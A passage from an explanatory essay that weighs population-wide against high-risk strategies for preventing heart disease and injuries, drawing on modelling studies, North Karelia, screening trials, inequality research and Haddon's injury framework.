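The two groups given statins were similar in size, but treating people by overall risk prevented more than twice as many deaths. Two-thirds of that group had cholesterol below 6.2. Some had very low levels, between 3 and 4, but were still more likely to die of heart disease than the average person with a level above 8. Rose himself had said that doctors should select people by their risk of illness rather than by a single measurement, so treating by overall risk partly followed his advice, using better tools.

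More than half of Canadians in this age range had less than a one in 1,000 chance of dying from heart disease within ten years. They accounted for only 0.5% of the deaths, so a measure aimed at them could prevent almost none of them. This is largely because risk varies so widely in a group that includes both 25-year-old women and 70-year-old men. Manuel and colleagues also included people who already had heart disease, who accounted for 35% of the predicted deaths. Doctors know who these people are and have good reason to give nearly all of them statins.

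In *Evaluating the impact of population and high-risk strategies for the primary prevention*, Emberson and colleagues (2004) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion by studying middle-aged British men and, as Manuel and colleagues note, leaving out those who already had heart disease. Aggressive treatment with four kinds of drug for the 6% of men whose ten-year risk was 30% or more would have prevented at most 11% of major heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Treating the 26% of men with a risk of 20% or more would have raised this to 34%.

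The break-even rule gives similar figures, 12% and 34%, if *k* is 0.65 and the drugs cut risk by two-thirds. So the rise in risk among these men seems to have been gentle, close to the first row of the worked table. That makes sense, because they were all of the same sex and of similar age, so doctors could make little use of the two best predictors of which men were at high risk.

### How big a change is possible

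Emberson and colleagues estimated that lowering every man's long-term cholesterol and blood pressure by 10% would prevent 45% of major events, far more than either drug strategy. This is partly because they corrected for the noise in single readings, which causes studies that rely on them to understate how much a person's long-term levels matter. The correction increases the estimated benefit of lowering those levels.

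The bigger issue is whether anyone could achieve such a change. For a man with a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of 130, a 10% cut is 13 millimetres of mercury. A later model of prevention in England assumed that compulsory salt limits would lower the average by 0.8 millimetres. Manuel and colleagues thought a 10% fall in cholesterol was optimistic too. They used 2% because that was the fall over ten years in a study of 21 countries.

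This choice has a large effect on their result. They calculated that the 2% cut would prevent as many deaths as treating the people at high overall risk if only 16% of those people took their statins. But if deaths fall in proportion to cholesterol, the cut would have to be about 7% to match treatment if half of them took the drugs, and about 14% if all of them did. Capewell wrote that many critics had attacked the "brave assumptions" behind the Canadian study. But Manuel and colleagues had declined to say which strategy was better, because so much depended on what each could achieve in practice and at what cost.

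*The projected impact of population and high-risk strategies for risk-factor control* (Vartiainen, Laatikainen and colleagues, 2011) uses figures between these extremes. It draws on a survey of 1,116 people aged 35 to 74 in rural south-eastern Australia who had never had a heart attack or stroke. In the population strategy, everyone's cholesterol fell by 10% and everyone's blood pressure by 5%. In the high-risk strategy, doctors lowered cholesterol to 4.5 in people at 6.5 or above, and systolic blood pressure to 140 in people at 160 or above. Among men, the population strategy prevented 19.3% of heart attacks, strokes and similar events over five years, compared with 12.6% for the high-risk strategy.

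The high-risk strategy would prevent more cases if the population strategy were half as successful. According to the paper, lowering men's cholesterol by 5% prevents 4.4% of events and lowering their blood pressure by 2.5% prevents 5.6%, a total of about 10%, which is less than the high-risk strategy prevents. Vartiainen and colleagues also selected people by single measurements, the method that did badly in the Canadian study, so selecting them by overall risk might have prevented more. Even with single measurements, treating women with high cholesterol prevented 17.2% of women's heart attacks and similar events, slightly more than the 15.6% prevented by lowering everyone's cholesterol by 10%.

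(The paper also presents its 19.3% as 193 events prevented per 1,000 people, which is a mistake. Only about 69 men in 1,000 would have had an event in the first place, and the strategy would have prevented about 13 of these.)

Using both strategies prevented 24.1% of events among men, compared with about 29% if each had kept its full proportional effect. The combined effect was smaller because once everyone's levels had fallen, fewer men qualified for treatment. For example, the share with cholesterol of 6.5 or above dropped from 15% to 4.3%. The strategies partly prevented the same cases, so the benefit of adding one depended on how much of the other was already in place.

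In a 2022 Polish study, *Effectiveness of Lifestyle Modification vs. Therapeutic, Preventative Strategies for Reducing Cardiovascular Risk*, the comparison depends heavily on how ambitious the treatment is. Without new prevention, its model predicted 13,148 first heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the local population over ten years. Small improvements in cholesterol and blood pressure, together with an end to smoking, prevented 25% of them. Moderate drug treatment prevented 18%, and treatment that brought everyone to ideal levels prevented 39%. However, the moderate treatment was the only strategy that did not include an end to smoking. In the Australian model, an end to smoking alone prevented about 9% of events among men, so it could account for the whole gap between the small improvements and the moderate treatment.

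### How many people actually get treated

In 2008 the *British Medical Journal* published Capewell's article opposite one by Rod Jackson and two colleagues, who argued that finding and treating people at high risk would bring large benefits. bpac NZ, a New Zealand organisation that publishes guidance for doctors, summarised both articles and mentioned the difficulty of identifying these patients accurately, getting people to attend screening and keeping them on treatment.

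These problems can change which strategy prevents more cases, even when everyone agrees about where the cases come from. In the Canadian study, people who already had heart disease accounted for 35% of the predicted deaths. A 40% cut in their risk, which Capewell thought optimistic, would prevent 14% of all the predicted deaths if every patient took the drugs. If fewer than half took them, as he expected, the drugs would prevent less than 7%.

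In *Cardiovascular screening to reduce the burden from cardiovascular disease*, Kypridemos, Allen and colleagues (2016) simulated England's national programme of health checks for people aged 40 to 74, including the losses at each stage. They assumed that half of those eligible would attend. Doctors would prescribe a statin to about 24% of attendees who had both high overall risk and raised cholesterol. About 80% of those prescribed one would stay on it, taking about 70% of their doses. Multiplied together, these figures mean the programme would deliver about 7% of the statin treatment it could have delivered.

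The model predicted that, without new measures, there would be about 1.4 million new cases of heart disease and stroke between 2016 and 2030. Universal screening would prevent about 19,000 of them, or 1.4%. A package of population measures (a tax on sugary drinks, compulsory limits on salt, cheaper fruit and vegetables, and stronger tobacco control) would prevent about 67,000, or nearly 5%. These changes were modest, but some of the assumptions were generous, such as half the population eating an extra portion of fruit or vegetables every day. Even if the package worked only half as well as expected, it would prevent more cases than screening. The result would be less certain if doctors prescribed statins to most eligible patients instead of just a quarter.

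Kypridemos and colleagues also found that screening only the poorest two-fifths of areas would prevent about 17,000 cases, almost as many as screening the whole country. This is partly because disease is more common in those areas and partly because the study made different assumptions about attendance. It used actual attendance figures for the national programme, in which 70% of attendees were at low risk, but assumed that attendees of the smaller programme would be typical of those eligible. Combining the smaller programme with the population package would prevent 82,000 cases, close to the sum of the two, because each removes only a small part of the problem and so they hardly overlap.

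### How big the high-risk group is

A small group can be at very high risk and still produce few cases. Mannan (2020), in *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, modelled what would happen if smoking fell to 10%, either in the whole country or in one group. About three-quarters of Australia's prisoners and homeless people smoked, but each group was less than 1% of the population, so reaching the target in either one added little to average life expectancy. People with a mental illness smoked much less than prisoners but were 17.5% of adults. Reaching the target among them added 0.28 years to men's average life expectancy, compared with 0.31 years for the whole population. For women, targeting people with a mental illness added more than targeting the whole population (0.21 years compared with 0.18).

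The point about size is right, but the numbers are doubtful. Cutting smoking from 26% to 10% among people with a mental illness would lower the national rate by about 3 percentage points. Cutting it to 10% among all men would lower their rate by about 7 points, yet the gains are nearly equal, which is odd. The paper gives a smoking rate of 86% for mentally ill men in the simulation, which would explain the result but is far above the survey figure. The gains from targeting prisoners are even stranger. Reducing smoking among prisoners, who are fewer than 0.2% of the population, raises average male life expectancy by 0.05 years. Even if every prisoner were a man, each would have to live about 13 years longer to produce that average. Mannan's recommendation to use both approaches is reasonable, but the model doesn't show which is better.

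### Conditions that favour each strategy

A high-risk strategy is likely to prevent more cases when:

- a small group produces a large share of the cases, and doctors can find its members cheaply, as they can with people who have already had a heart attack
- much of the difference in risk comes from things nobody can change, such as age
- treatment greatly reduces risk and most patients keep taking it
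- the only effective measures have side effects that people at low risk have no good reason to accept.

A population strategy is likely to prevent more cases when:

- most cases come from people at ordinary risk, or nobody can tell in advance who will fall ill
- a law or a change to a product can lower everyone's exposure by a worthwhile amount, without each person having to do anything
- few people attend screening, or doctors treat few of those who need it.

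## Which strategy cut deaths from heart disease?

Deaths from coronary heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, have fallen steeply in rich countries since the 1970s. *Screening for cardiovascular disease risk and subsequent management* (Bovet, Chiolero and colleagues, 2015) reports that the West's age-adjusted death rate from heart disease and stroke together fell by more than 70% in four decades. During those decades people smoked less and changed what they ate, and doctors gained much better drugs and operations. Researchers often use a model called IMPACT to estimate how many lives each change saved.

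### Dividing up the decline

IMPACT estimates how many deaths each change prevented. Researchers then compare the total with the actual fall, and anything left over counts as unexplained.

For blood pressure and cholesterol, they multiply the number of deaths in the first year by the fall in the average level, and then by a figure from earlier studies for how much the death rate falls with each unit. For smoking they use the *population attributable risk* (PAR), the share of deaths that would not have happened if nobody smoked:

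PAR = *p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1))

Here *p* is the share of people who smoke and *RR* is the relative risk for smokers. Suppose smokers are twice as likely as non-smokers to die of heart disease, and the share of people who smoke falls from 40% to 20%. The PAR falls from 29% to 17%, so in the model, the change prevents 12% of the first year's deaths.

To estimate how many deaths a treatment prevented, researchers multiply the number of patients by the share who received it, their death rate and the proportion by which the treatment cut deaths in trials. If half of 10,000 patients get a drug that lowers a 20% death rate by a quarter, the estimate is 250 deaths prevented.

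Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022), in *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, combined 22 studies that used the model. On average, falling risk factors accounted for 48% of the decline in deaths and medical care for 42%, with 9% unexplained. The share for risk factors ranged from 19% to 73%, and the share for medical care from 25% to 56%. These are some of the results:

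| Place | Years | Falling risk factors | Medical care | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 1981–2006 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| Finland | 1982–1997 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| England and Wales | 1981–2000 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| England and Wales | 2000–2007 | 34% | 52% | 14% |
| United States | 1980–2000 | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| Japan | 1980–2012 | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| Barbados | 1990–2012 | 19% | 56% | 25% |

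The paper reports that risk factors had the larger share in 15 studies and medical care in seven, but its table shows 14 and eight. The later study of England and Wales seems to be missing from the count. The results also differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any one country. The usual measure of inconsistency between studies was 100%, the maximum.

### Why 48 to 42 is not the score

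Ahmadi and Lanphear call the first share the effect of the population strategy and take it as support for Rose. But IMPACT counts a fall in average blood pressure the same way whether it came from a government limit on salt in bread, people changing their diet unprompted, or doctors putting more people on blood pressure tablets, which is the high-risk strategy. Bovet and colleagues make the same unsupported inference when they attribute 50–60% of the decline to public health measures aimed at everyone.

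The share for medical care doesn't measure Rose's high-risk strategy either. Rose meant that strategy for people who were still well, but the share includes clot-dissolving drugs given during a heart attack and long-term treatment for people who already have heart disease. Risk factors also fall in both healthy people and heart patients, so Björck, Capewell and colleagues (2015) used IMPACT to count the two groups separately in *Decline in Coronary Mortality in Sweden between 1986 and 2002*.

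Some doctors doubted that anyone could explain the decline. *Should Every Cow Carry a Government Health Warning?* (1987), an article in a Bristol medical journal, pointed out that coronary deaths in the United States had fallen equally among old and young, rich and poor, and black and white people. The writer did not believe that a poor, elderly black woman in Washington had changed her habits, or benefited from new treatments, as much as a rich young white man in the suburbs. Only a clinical trial of dietary advice would have convinced him.

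An equal fall in every group would fit a cause that everyone shared, such as the food supply, and so would fit Rose's theory well. But it would also fit a cause that the model omits. Ahmadi and Lanphear say that exposure to lead and air pollution fell alongside coronary deaths, and that by omitting them the model understates the effect of population measures. Yet the model already accounts for about 91% of the decline without them. If cleaner air and less lead account for more than the remaining 9%, the model must overestimate the effect of something else, which could be diet, smoking or drugs.

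### North Karelia

The best-known attempt to lower a whole population's risk of heart disease began in North Karelia, a poor rural province in eastern Finland. In the early 1970s, about 690 in every 100,000 men aged 35 to 64 died of coronary disease there each year, compared with 470 in Finland as a whole. Vartiainen's *The North Karelia Project* (2018) calls the province's rate the highest ever measured in any population. Local representatives petitioned the government to act, and the project began in 1972.

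Much of the work was persuasion. In the first five years, local newspapers carried 342 articles about diet and 769 about other risk factors, and the organisers distributed over 100,000 leaflets. The dietary advice included switching from whole milk and butter to low-fat milk and soft margarine. Housewives' associations held 344 "parties of long life", where they cooked healthy food for the village. The project also changed what people could buy. Food companies gradually cut the salt in processed food, which supplied about 80% of the salt people ate. The project's leader campaigned for a national Tobacco Act, which came into force in 1977 and banned tobacco advertising, sales to children under 16 and smoking in some public places.

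By 2012, average cholesterol in the province had fallen by 21%, and men's average systolic blood pressure had fallen from 149 to 134. The share of people who put butter on their bread fell from almost 90% in 1972 to less than 10% by 2007. Deaths from coronary disease in middle age fell by 84% between 1972 and 2014. Vartiainen, one of the project's own researchers, credits two-thirds of the decline to changes in risk factors and one-third to new treatments.

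Finland achieved changes that some modellers had thought optimistic, such as a 10% fall in cholesterol, but it took forty years. Statins accounted for only 0.14 of the total fall in cholesterol of about 1.46 millimoles per litre.

The dispute is over how much of this the project caused. Its researchers compared North Karelia with the neighbouring province of Kuopio. Blood pressure and men's cholesterol fell faster in North Karelia for the first five years. Smoking among men fell from 51% to 36% in ten years in North Karelia, and from 49% to 43% in Kuopio. After that, the two provinces improved at about the same rate.

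Supporters can argue that Kuopio stopped being a fair comparison after 1977, when the organisers took their methods to the rest of the country. If those methods worked, Kuopio should have caught up. Sceptics can argue that Finns everywhere were changing their habits anyway, and that North Karelia simply started earlier or from a worse position. The project compared only two provinces and didn't choose at random which one got the programme first, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

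Between the start of the North Karelia Project and 2011, the death rate among middle-aged men in Finland as a whole fell from 470 to about 100 per 100,000. If the rate in North Karelia had fallen by the same proportion, it would have reached about 147. It reached about 100, so only about 8% of the province's fall was beyond the national trend. The other 92% may be largely due to the programme, which was extended nationally, or may have had little to do with it.

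The North Karelia project also treated people with high blood pressure individually, so it was not a pure test of the population strategy. The organisers set up a register of 17,022 people with high blood pressure, nearly a tenth of the province's population. Nurses in special clinics saw most of them two or three times a year, and doctors prescribed drugs. Their systolic pressure fell by an average of 19 millimetres of mercury in three years. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because people with an unusually high reading tend to have a lower one next time. If all of it was real, it would have lowered the province's average by nearly 2 millimetres.

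### Giving advice and changing the surroundings

In the 1980s, three American projects tried to repeat North Karelia's success: the Stanford Five-City Project in California, the Minnesota Heart Health Program and the Pawtucket Heart Health Program in Rhode Island. They relied mainly on education, using the media, classes and local events to persuade whole towns to live more healthily, and researchers compared these towns with similar ones. Smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure were falling in the comparison towns too, and on the whole the projects added little to these declines.

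Other early community projects had similar trouble. *Cardiovascular Diseases in Central and Eastern Europe* reports that even well-funded ones had only modest effects on illness and deaths, with a few exceptions. Its three explanations are problems with the research methods, background trends, and people's limited contact with the programmes. The last is a problem with the programmes themselves, since someone who sees a few leaflets a year still shops in the same supermarket and works with the same smokers.

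Community programmes did have some effect on risk factors. *Bridging the implementation gap in cardiovascular prevention* describes an analysis by Soltani and colleagues of 48 programmes, which lowered systolic blood pressure by an average of 2.9 millimetres of mercury. That would be worthwhile if it lasted, since the designers of a Chinese trial described below calculated that a lasting fall of just 1.6 millimetres would prevent about one stroke in 12.

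Salt substitutes can reduce strokes and deaths without people having to change how they cook. In the Salt Substitute and Stroke Study (Neal and colleagues, 2021), researchers randomly chose half of 600 villages in rural China to receive a salt in which potassium chloride replaced about a quarter of the sodium chloride. Over about five years, participants in those villages had 14% fewer strokes and 12% fewer deaths than participants in the other villages. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two Finnish provinces. But all the participants had either already had a stroke or were at least 60 with high blood pressure, so the trial tested a measure meant for whole populations on people at high risk. People at low risk would probably gain less.

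Laws can act quickly too. After Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006, hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies fell by 14% among smokers and 21% among people who had never smoked (Capewell and Graham, 2010, *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?*). The larger fall was among people whom no doctor could have helped by persuading them to quit. Coronary deaths were already declining in Scotland, so the law may not have caused the whole fall in admissions.

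Deaths from heart disease also fell markedly in Poland and Cuba after the collapse of the Soviet Union. *Effect of screening and lifestyle counselling on incidence of ischaemic heart disease* (Jørgensen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2014) attributes this to changes in diet and physical activity across society. These falls support Rose's claim that shared conditions can drive the rate of a disease. They are weaker evidence for public health policy, because the changes resulted from an economic collapse and not from an effort to prevent heart disease.

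The term "population strategy" is too broad for judging the evidence. A leaflet sent to every household and a limit on salt in bread both reach everyone, but the leaflet works only if millions of people each decide to act on it. In that respect, it is more like a doctor's advice to a high-risk patient.

### Trials of screening

Researchers have tested screening of healthy people more rigorously than most population measures, because they can randomly choose whom to invite. The results have mostly been disappointing.

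Jørgensen and colleagues ran one of the largest trials, Inter99, among 59,616 people aged 30 to 60 in the suburbs of Copenhagen. They invited 11,629 for screening, and 52% came. Those with unhealthy habits received personal counselling up to four times in five years, and those at high risk could also join group sessions on smoking, diet and exercise. The other 47,987 people didn't know about the trial. The researchers used national registers to find out who fell ill or died.

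After ten years, the group invited to screening had about as much heart disease as the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 1.03, where 1 means no difference and a lower figure means less heart disease in the invited group. The margin of error ran from 0.94 to 1.13, so the programme is unlikely to have cut heart disease by more than 6%. Only half the people invited took part, so a cut of up to about 12% among those who did is still possible.

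Many participants had given up smoking, and their diets had improved. But these results came from people who returned after five years, and a third did not return. Jørgensen and colleagues also describe two problems that Rose had foreseen. People with less healthy lifestyles are more likely to refuse or drop out, and those who do change find it hard to live differently from everyone around them.

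Inter99 relied on advice and left any drug treatment to the participants' own doctors. An earlier trial by Wilhelmsen and colleagues invited 10,000 middle-aged men for screening and used drugs to treat high blood pressure and high cholesterol, but it also found no effect on heart disease, stroke or deaths.

Cochrane's *General health checks for reducing illness and mortality*, a review of all the randomised trials up to January 2018, reached the same conclusion from trials with 251,891 participants. The review suggests that family doctors may already spot and treat high-risk people who come in about something else. If so, the trials show that health checks add little to good ordinary care, and they might help more in a country without such care.

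A newer review, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults*, includes DanMONICA, a Danish trial that followed people for 30 years and found no benefit for heart disease. People invited for checks had 14% more strokes. An early trial had no effect on men in general, but strokes fell by 30% among those whose systolic blood pressure was 175 or more.

| Trial or review | Participants | Outcome | Ratio, invited to not invited (margin of error) |
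|---|---|---|---|
| Inter99 | 59,616 | Heart disease | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| DanMONICA | 17,845 | Heart disease | 0.99 (0.92–1.07) |
| Cochrane, 11 trials | 233,298 | Deaths from any cause | 1.00 (0.97–1.03) |
| DANCAVAS | 46,611 | Deaths from any cause | 0.95 (0.90–1.00) |
| DANCAVAS II | 31,268 | Deaths from any cause | 0.94 (0.86–1.03) |

The last two trials are more encouraging. In both, Danish researchers invited older men for tests, including a scan that measures calcium in the heart's arteries. The first trial, DANCAVAS, covered men aged 65 to 74. *Computed tomography and coronary artery calcium score for screening* reports that after 5.6 years the invited men had a 5% lower death rate, just short of statistical significance. The men under 70 seemed to benefit most, so the researchers ran a second trial with men aged 60 to 64. Lindholt and Frost (2025) report in *Outcomes of cardiovascular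 screening in men aged 60–64 years* that 9.3% of the invited men died within about seven years, compared with 9.9% of those not invited. This difference could also be due to chance.

The two trials look better together than either does alone. Simply pooling their results gives a death rate about 5% lower among the men invited, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1% to 9%. More than a third of the men invited to the second trial never came, so the benefit to those who did may be larger. But 6.0% of the invited men in that trial had severe bleeding, compared with 5.1% of the others, probably because the treatment included aspirin. For every 1,000 men invited, nine more had severe bleeding and six fewer died.

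A scan isn't always better than a questionnaire, though. *Screening Strategies for Silent Myocardial Ischemia in Individuals With Diabetes* pooled four trials of tests for hidden heart disease in people with diabetes, who are already at high risk, and found that testing didn't significantly reduce heart attacks and similar events.

### What nobody has tested

Many national guidelines now tell doctors to calculate a patient's overall risk and prescribe drugs if it exceeds a set level. Feigin, Martins and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty years on from the introduction of the high risk strategy*, searched for randomised trials of this approach in people who had not yet had a heart attack or stroke, and found none. They say guidelines adopted it based on observational studies and models.

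Feigin and colleagues do cite evidence that the drugs work. In an analysis of 51 trials, with 358,707 participants, blood pressure drugs reduced heart attacks and strokes by a similar proportion whatever people's starting blood pressure. But no trial has tested the whole process of calculating risk, choosing whom to treat and keeping them on treatment. Feigin and colleagues also doubt how much we can learn about this process from existing screening trials, because Inter99 relied on counselling and many of the trials in the Cochrane review were old and tested general check-ups.

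An American trial, Million Hearts, came closest. It paid medical practices to assess and reduce their patients' risk, and first heart attacks and strokes fell. Feigin and colleagues are unconvinced, partly because there was no clear effect among high-risk patients alone and a third of the participating organisations supplied no risk estimates. They also object that the practices had volunteered and may have been keen to improve even without the money, though they acknowledge that this would tend to hide a benefit.

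They conclude that doctors should offer drugs to more people, including many at moderate risk. Bovet and colleagues, however, conclude from similar evidence that a poor country with a small drug budget should treat high-risk patients first. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, it prevents more heart attacks per 1,000 patients in that group.

A trial in 120 Chinese villages tested whether treating people at high risk would lower blood pressure in the whole population (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2024, *Population-wide impact of a pragmatic program to identify and manage individuals*). Doctors in 60 of the villages learned to identify people at high risk, see them monthly and give them blood pressure drugs and aspirin. They treated 5,654 people, whose systolic pressure fell by an average of 19.8 millimetres of mercury. After two years, independent surveyors measured random samples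 of older people in all the villages. Average blood pressure was no lower in the treated villages than in the others.

One reason is that the programme reached too few people. Only about a third of older villagers were at high risk, and fewer than half of those received regular care. Chen and colleagues calculate that the average could have fallen by at most 3.3 millimetres. Some of the 19.8-millimetre drop was probably not real, since the doctors chose many of these patients for having a high reading. The doctors also took the readings themselves and received bonuses for good performance.

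The trial is weaker evidence against the high-risk strategy than it looks. The share of older people taking blood pressure drugs rose only about 8 percentage points more in the programme's villages than in the others. Even if the drugs lowered the pressure of each extra person treated by 20 millimetres, the average would fall by just 1.6. The trial's margin of error included a fall of 2.2 millimetres, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. Counting strokes would also have been a fairer test than average blood pressure, because the strategy isn't meant to change most people's blood pressure.

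### Does screening distract from policy?

In 2008 the British government planned to offer health checks to everyone in England aged 40 to 74. It expected them to prevent up to 9,500 heart attacks and strokes and 2,000 deaths a year. This was the background to the debate in the *British Medical Journal* between Rod Jackson's group and Simon Capewell.

Jackson and his colleagues wanted doctors to start with people who had already had a heart attack or stroke. According to Medical Xpress' *Will screening for cardiovascular problems be effective?* (2008), they said these people made up 5–6% of those aged 35 to 74 but had between a third and a half of all major coronary events. Giving half of them aspirin, statins and blood pressure drugs would cut the national rate by 10% in less than ten years. Most were not getting all three. They warned against offering drugs to lower-risk people until doctors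 had found and treated these patients.

Capewell's argument was mainly about people who had not yet fallen ill. He said that screening them would turn healthy people into lifelong patients and suggest that "the doctor can fix it". His most serious charge was that it would let politicians tick a "mission accomplished" box and neglect cheaper measures, such as Denmark's ban on trans fats (artificial fats once common in processed food).

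Both sides were partly right, about different groups of patients. The later trials support Capewell's doubts about general health checks. They don't count against Jackson's first priority, because people who have had a heart attack are easy to find and already know they need treatment.

It is harder to test whether screening distracts from population measures. England went ahead with the checks, and Feigin and colleagues put their cost at £450 million a year in 2015. They cite an estimate that the checks prevent one death from heart disease or stroke a year for every 4,762 people who attend. Ahmadi and Lanphear report that about 95% of American health spending goes on medical care and 4% on prevention. They also found that only 3% of the National Institutes of Health's spending on coronary disease research between 2008 and 2019 went to population studies. These figures show that treatment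 gets far more money, but not that population measures would get more if screening stopped. Banning trans fats costs a government very little, so it competes with screening mainly for political attention.

Politicians do find screening attractive. Jørgensen and colleagues recall that left-wing parties in Denmark promised health checks at the 2011 election, although they changed their minds soon after taking power. But Finland built up its blood pressure clinics in the same years that it prepared its Tobacco Act, so screening doesn't have to displace legislation. Bovet and colleagues expect the two strategies to help each other, because patients on treatment may be more willing to support public health laws. Capewell's charge remains plausible but unproven, because neither side has compared countries with and without screening programmes to see which passed more laws.

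### Which strategy widens inequality?

Poorer people have more heart disease, so a strategy that mainly helps the better-off widens the gap. Capewell and Graham argue that the high-risk strategy usually does this. A patient has to turn up for screening, understand the result, get a prescription and keep taking the tablets, and disadvantage can lower the chance of success at each step. They cite studies from Britain and Denmark in which statin use varied with social class, even though both countries' health systems aim to treat everyone equally. Better-off smokers also tend to get more help to quit and are more likely to succeed.

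The case for the population strategy starts with a hypothetical law that halves everyone's risk of a heart attack. If 4% of poor people and 2% of rich people would otherwise have one over some period, the law cuts those rates to 2% and 1%. The absolute gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1, but poor people are still twice as likely as rich people to have a heart attack. People who argue about whether a policy is fair may therefore be using different measures of inequality.

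Some measures have had the effect this arithmetic predicts. Hospital admissions fell by about the same amount in every social group after Scotland's smoking ban. After American food companies began adding folic acid to cereals in 1996, differences in blood levels of the vitamin between social groups shrank by 67%.

The German Cardiovascular Prevention Study gave advice to the whole population through professionals and the media, but high cholesterol became less common only in the upper social groups. Capewell and Graham borrow a distinction from McLaren and colleagues between "agentic" measures, which depend on each person changing their own behaviour, and "structural" ones, which change the surroundings. Most of Capewell and Graham's evidence that the high-risk strategy widens inequality is actually about agentic measures, which include health campaigns aimed at everyone.

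Structural measures don't always work equally well for everyone either. Ontario banned smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces and restricted tobacco displays in shops. Smoking fell overall, but 34% of adults who had not finished secondary school still smoked, compared with 11% of those with a degree.

Screening doesn't have to widen the gap if organisers put enough effort into it. In Norsjö, a municipality in northern Sweden, doctors screened and counselled patients while grocery shops changed their food labels and schools joined in. People's predicted risk of dying from heart disease and stroke fell by 36%, compared with 1% in a comparison area, and less privileged people benefited more. The county of Västerbotten, which includes Norsjö, went on to invite all its residents for screening and a talk with a nurse at 40, 50 and 60. *Evaluation after delayed and repeated intervention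 in the VIPVIZA-extended randomized controlled trial* reports only small social differences in who took part. The county also had lower death rates than Sweden as a whole between 1990 and 2006, even including people who didn't take part. The county wasn't chosen at random, so other differences between Västerbotten and the rest of Sweden may explain part of that result.

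## Which strategy cut deaths from injury?

Injuries are a useful second test of Rose's argument because the results come quickly. A seat belt can prevent an injury in a fraction of a second, whereas a change of diet may take decades to prevent a heart attack. People working on injury prevention also started with a high-risk strategy and then mostly abandoned it.

### The search for accident-prone people

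During the First World War, the British statistician Major Greenwood (Major was his first name) worked for the Ministry of Munitions. In 1919 he and Hilda Woods published a report on how accidents were distributed among individual workers, according to *Hilda Mary Woods MBE, DSc, LRAM, FSS (1892–1971)*. They found that a small share of the workers in a British factory had most of the accidents, according to *Measuring Failures Proneness*. Over the next two decades, psychologists developed the idea of "accident proneness". The obvious remedy was to find accident-prone people and move them to safer jobs or keep them off the roads.

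But a few people will have a large share of the accidents even if everyone is equally careful. Suppose 1,000 identical workers have 500 accidents a year between them. By luck alone, about 90 of them will have two or more, and those 90 will account for 39% of the accidents. The next year they will have about 45 accidents, the same as any other 90 workers.

Suppose instead that the workers really do differ, and that one in ten has more than 2.3 times the average risk. About 110 workers will now have two or more accidents in the first year, making up 56% of the total. If their employer dismisses them all, he removes only 26% of the next year's accidents, because many of them were just unlucky. Once he has replaced them with average workers, the saving falls to 15%. (This assumes that risk follows an exponential distribution, in which most people are below average and a few are far above it.)

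In a real workplace, someone may also have many accidents simply because they work on a dangerous machine. Accident proneness gradually disappeared as an explanation, according to *The bones of the insane*, which compares it with a discredited theory about psychiatric patients. The belief that human failings caused most accidents lasted longer. In 1962 almost two-thirds of reported accidents in British factories came from five ordinary sources, such as falls and the use of hand tools. *Accidents and Apathy* quotes the Chief Inspector of Factories, who thought the law could make an employer fence off a machine but could do little about human error.

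### Injury as a transfer of energy

William Haddon, an American doctor who became president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, instead treated injuries as transfers of energy in *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies* (Haddon, 1973). Energy from a moving car, a flame or an electric cable harms a body when it arrives in an amount or at a speed the body can't withstand. A driver may crash because he is tired and die because his chest hits the steering column, and there are ways to prevent that impact without preventing the crash.

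Haddon's ten strategies follow the energy from its source to the victim. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists them:

1. eliminate the hazard
2. reduce its amount
3. prevent its release
4. change how fast or how widely it spreads
5. separate it from people in space or time
6. put a barrier in between
7. change its basic qualities
8. make people more resistant
9. counter the damage already done
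10. stabilise, heal and rehabilitate the injured.

*Reducing Injuries and Their Results* gives everyday examples, including safety catches on guns, padded dashboards, cloth that burns slowly and electric lines placed out of reach. None of these requires identifying who is accident-prone.

Speed limits reduce a moving car's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed. Slowing from 90 to 80 kilometres an hour cuts the speed by 11% and the energy by 21%.

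Haddon also devised a table, now called the Haddon matrix, for finding places to intervene. Its rows are the periods before, during and after the event, and its columns are the person, the equipment and the surroundings. Here it is for an invented crash in which a tired driver on a rural road drifts across the centre line into an oncoming car.

| | Driver | Car | Road and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
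| Before the crash | Has slept badly and had two drinks | Gives no warning when it leaves its lane | Has a high speed limit and nothing between the lanes |
| During the crash | Isn't wearing a seat belt | Has no air bag and a rigid steering column | Brings the two cars together head-on |
| After the crash | Is 74 and heals slowly | Has jammed doors and a leaking fuel tank | Is 40 minutes from the nearest ambulance |

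A police officer looking for someone to blame would consider only the top left-hand cell, but an engineer could intervene in any of the nine. A barrier between the lanes would probably have saved this driver whether he was tired, drunk or looking at his phone.

### Protection that works by itself

Some measures, such as air bags, protect people automatically, while others require them to do something each time, such as fastening a seat belt. The difference matters because, as with tablets, the total benefit depends on how many people use the device.

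ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, reports that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by about 45%. If one person in five wears one, belts prevent about 9% of the deaths that would otherwise occur. The magazine also cites the injury epidemiologist Leon Robertson, who put the reduction from electronic stability control at 42%. This system automatically brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, so it protects nearly everyone in a car that has it, although new cars take many years to replace old ones.

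Seat belts came close to saving as many lives as they could only after people started wearing them. According to Safe Home Alabama's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws*, belts saved an estimated 13,941 lives in the United States in 2015 and would have saved another 2,804 if everyone in a fatal crash had worn one. Frontal air bags saved an estimated 2,573 lives that year.

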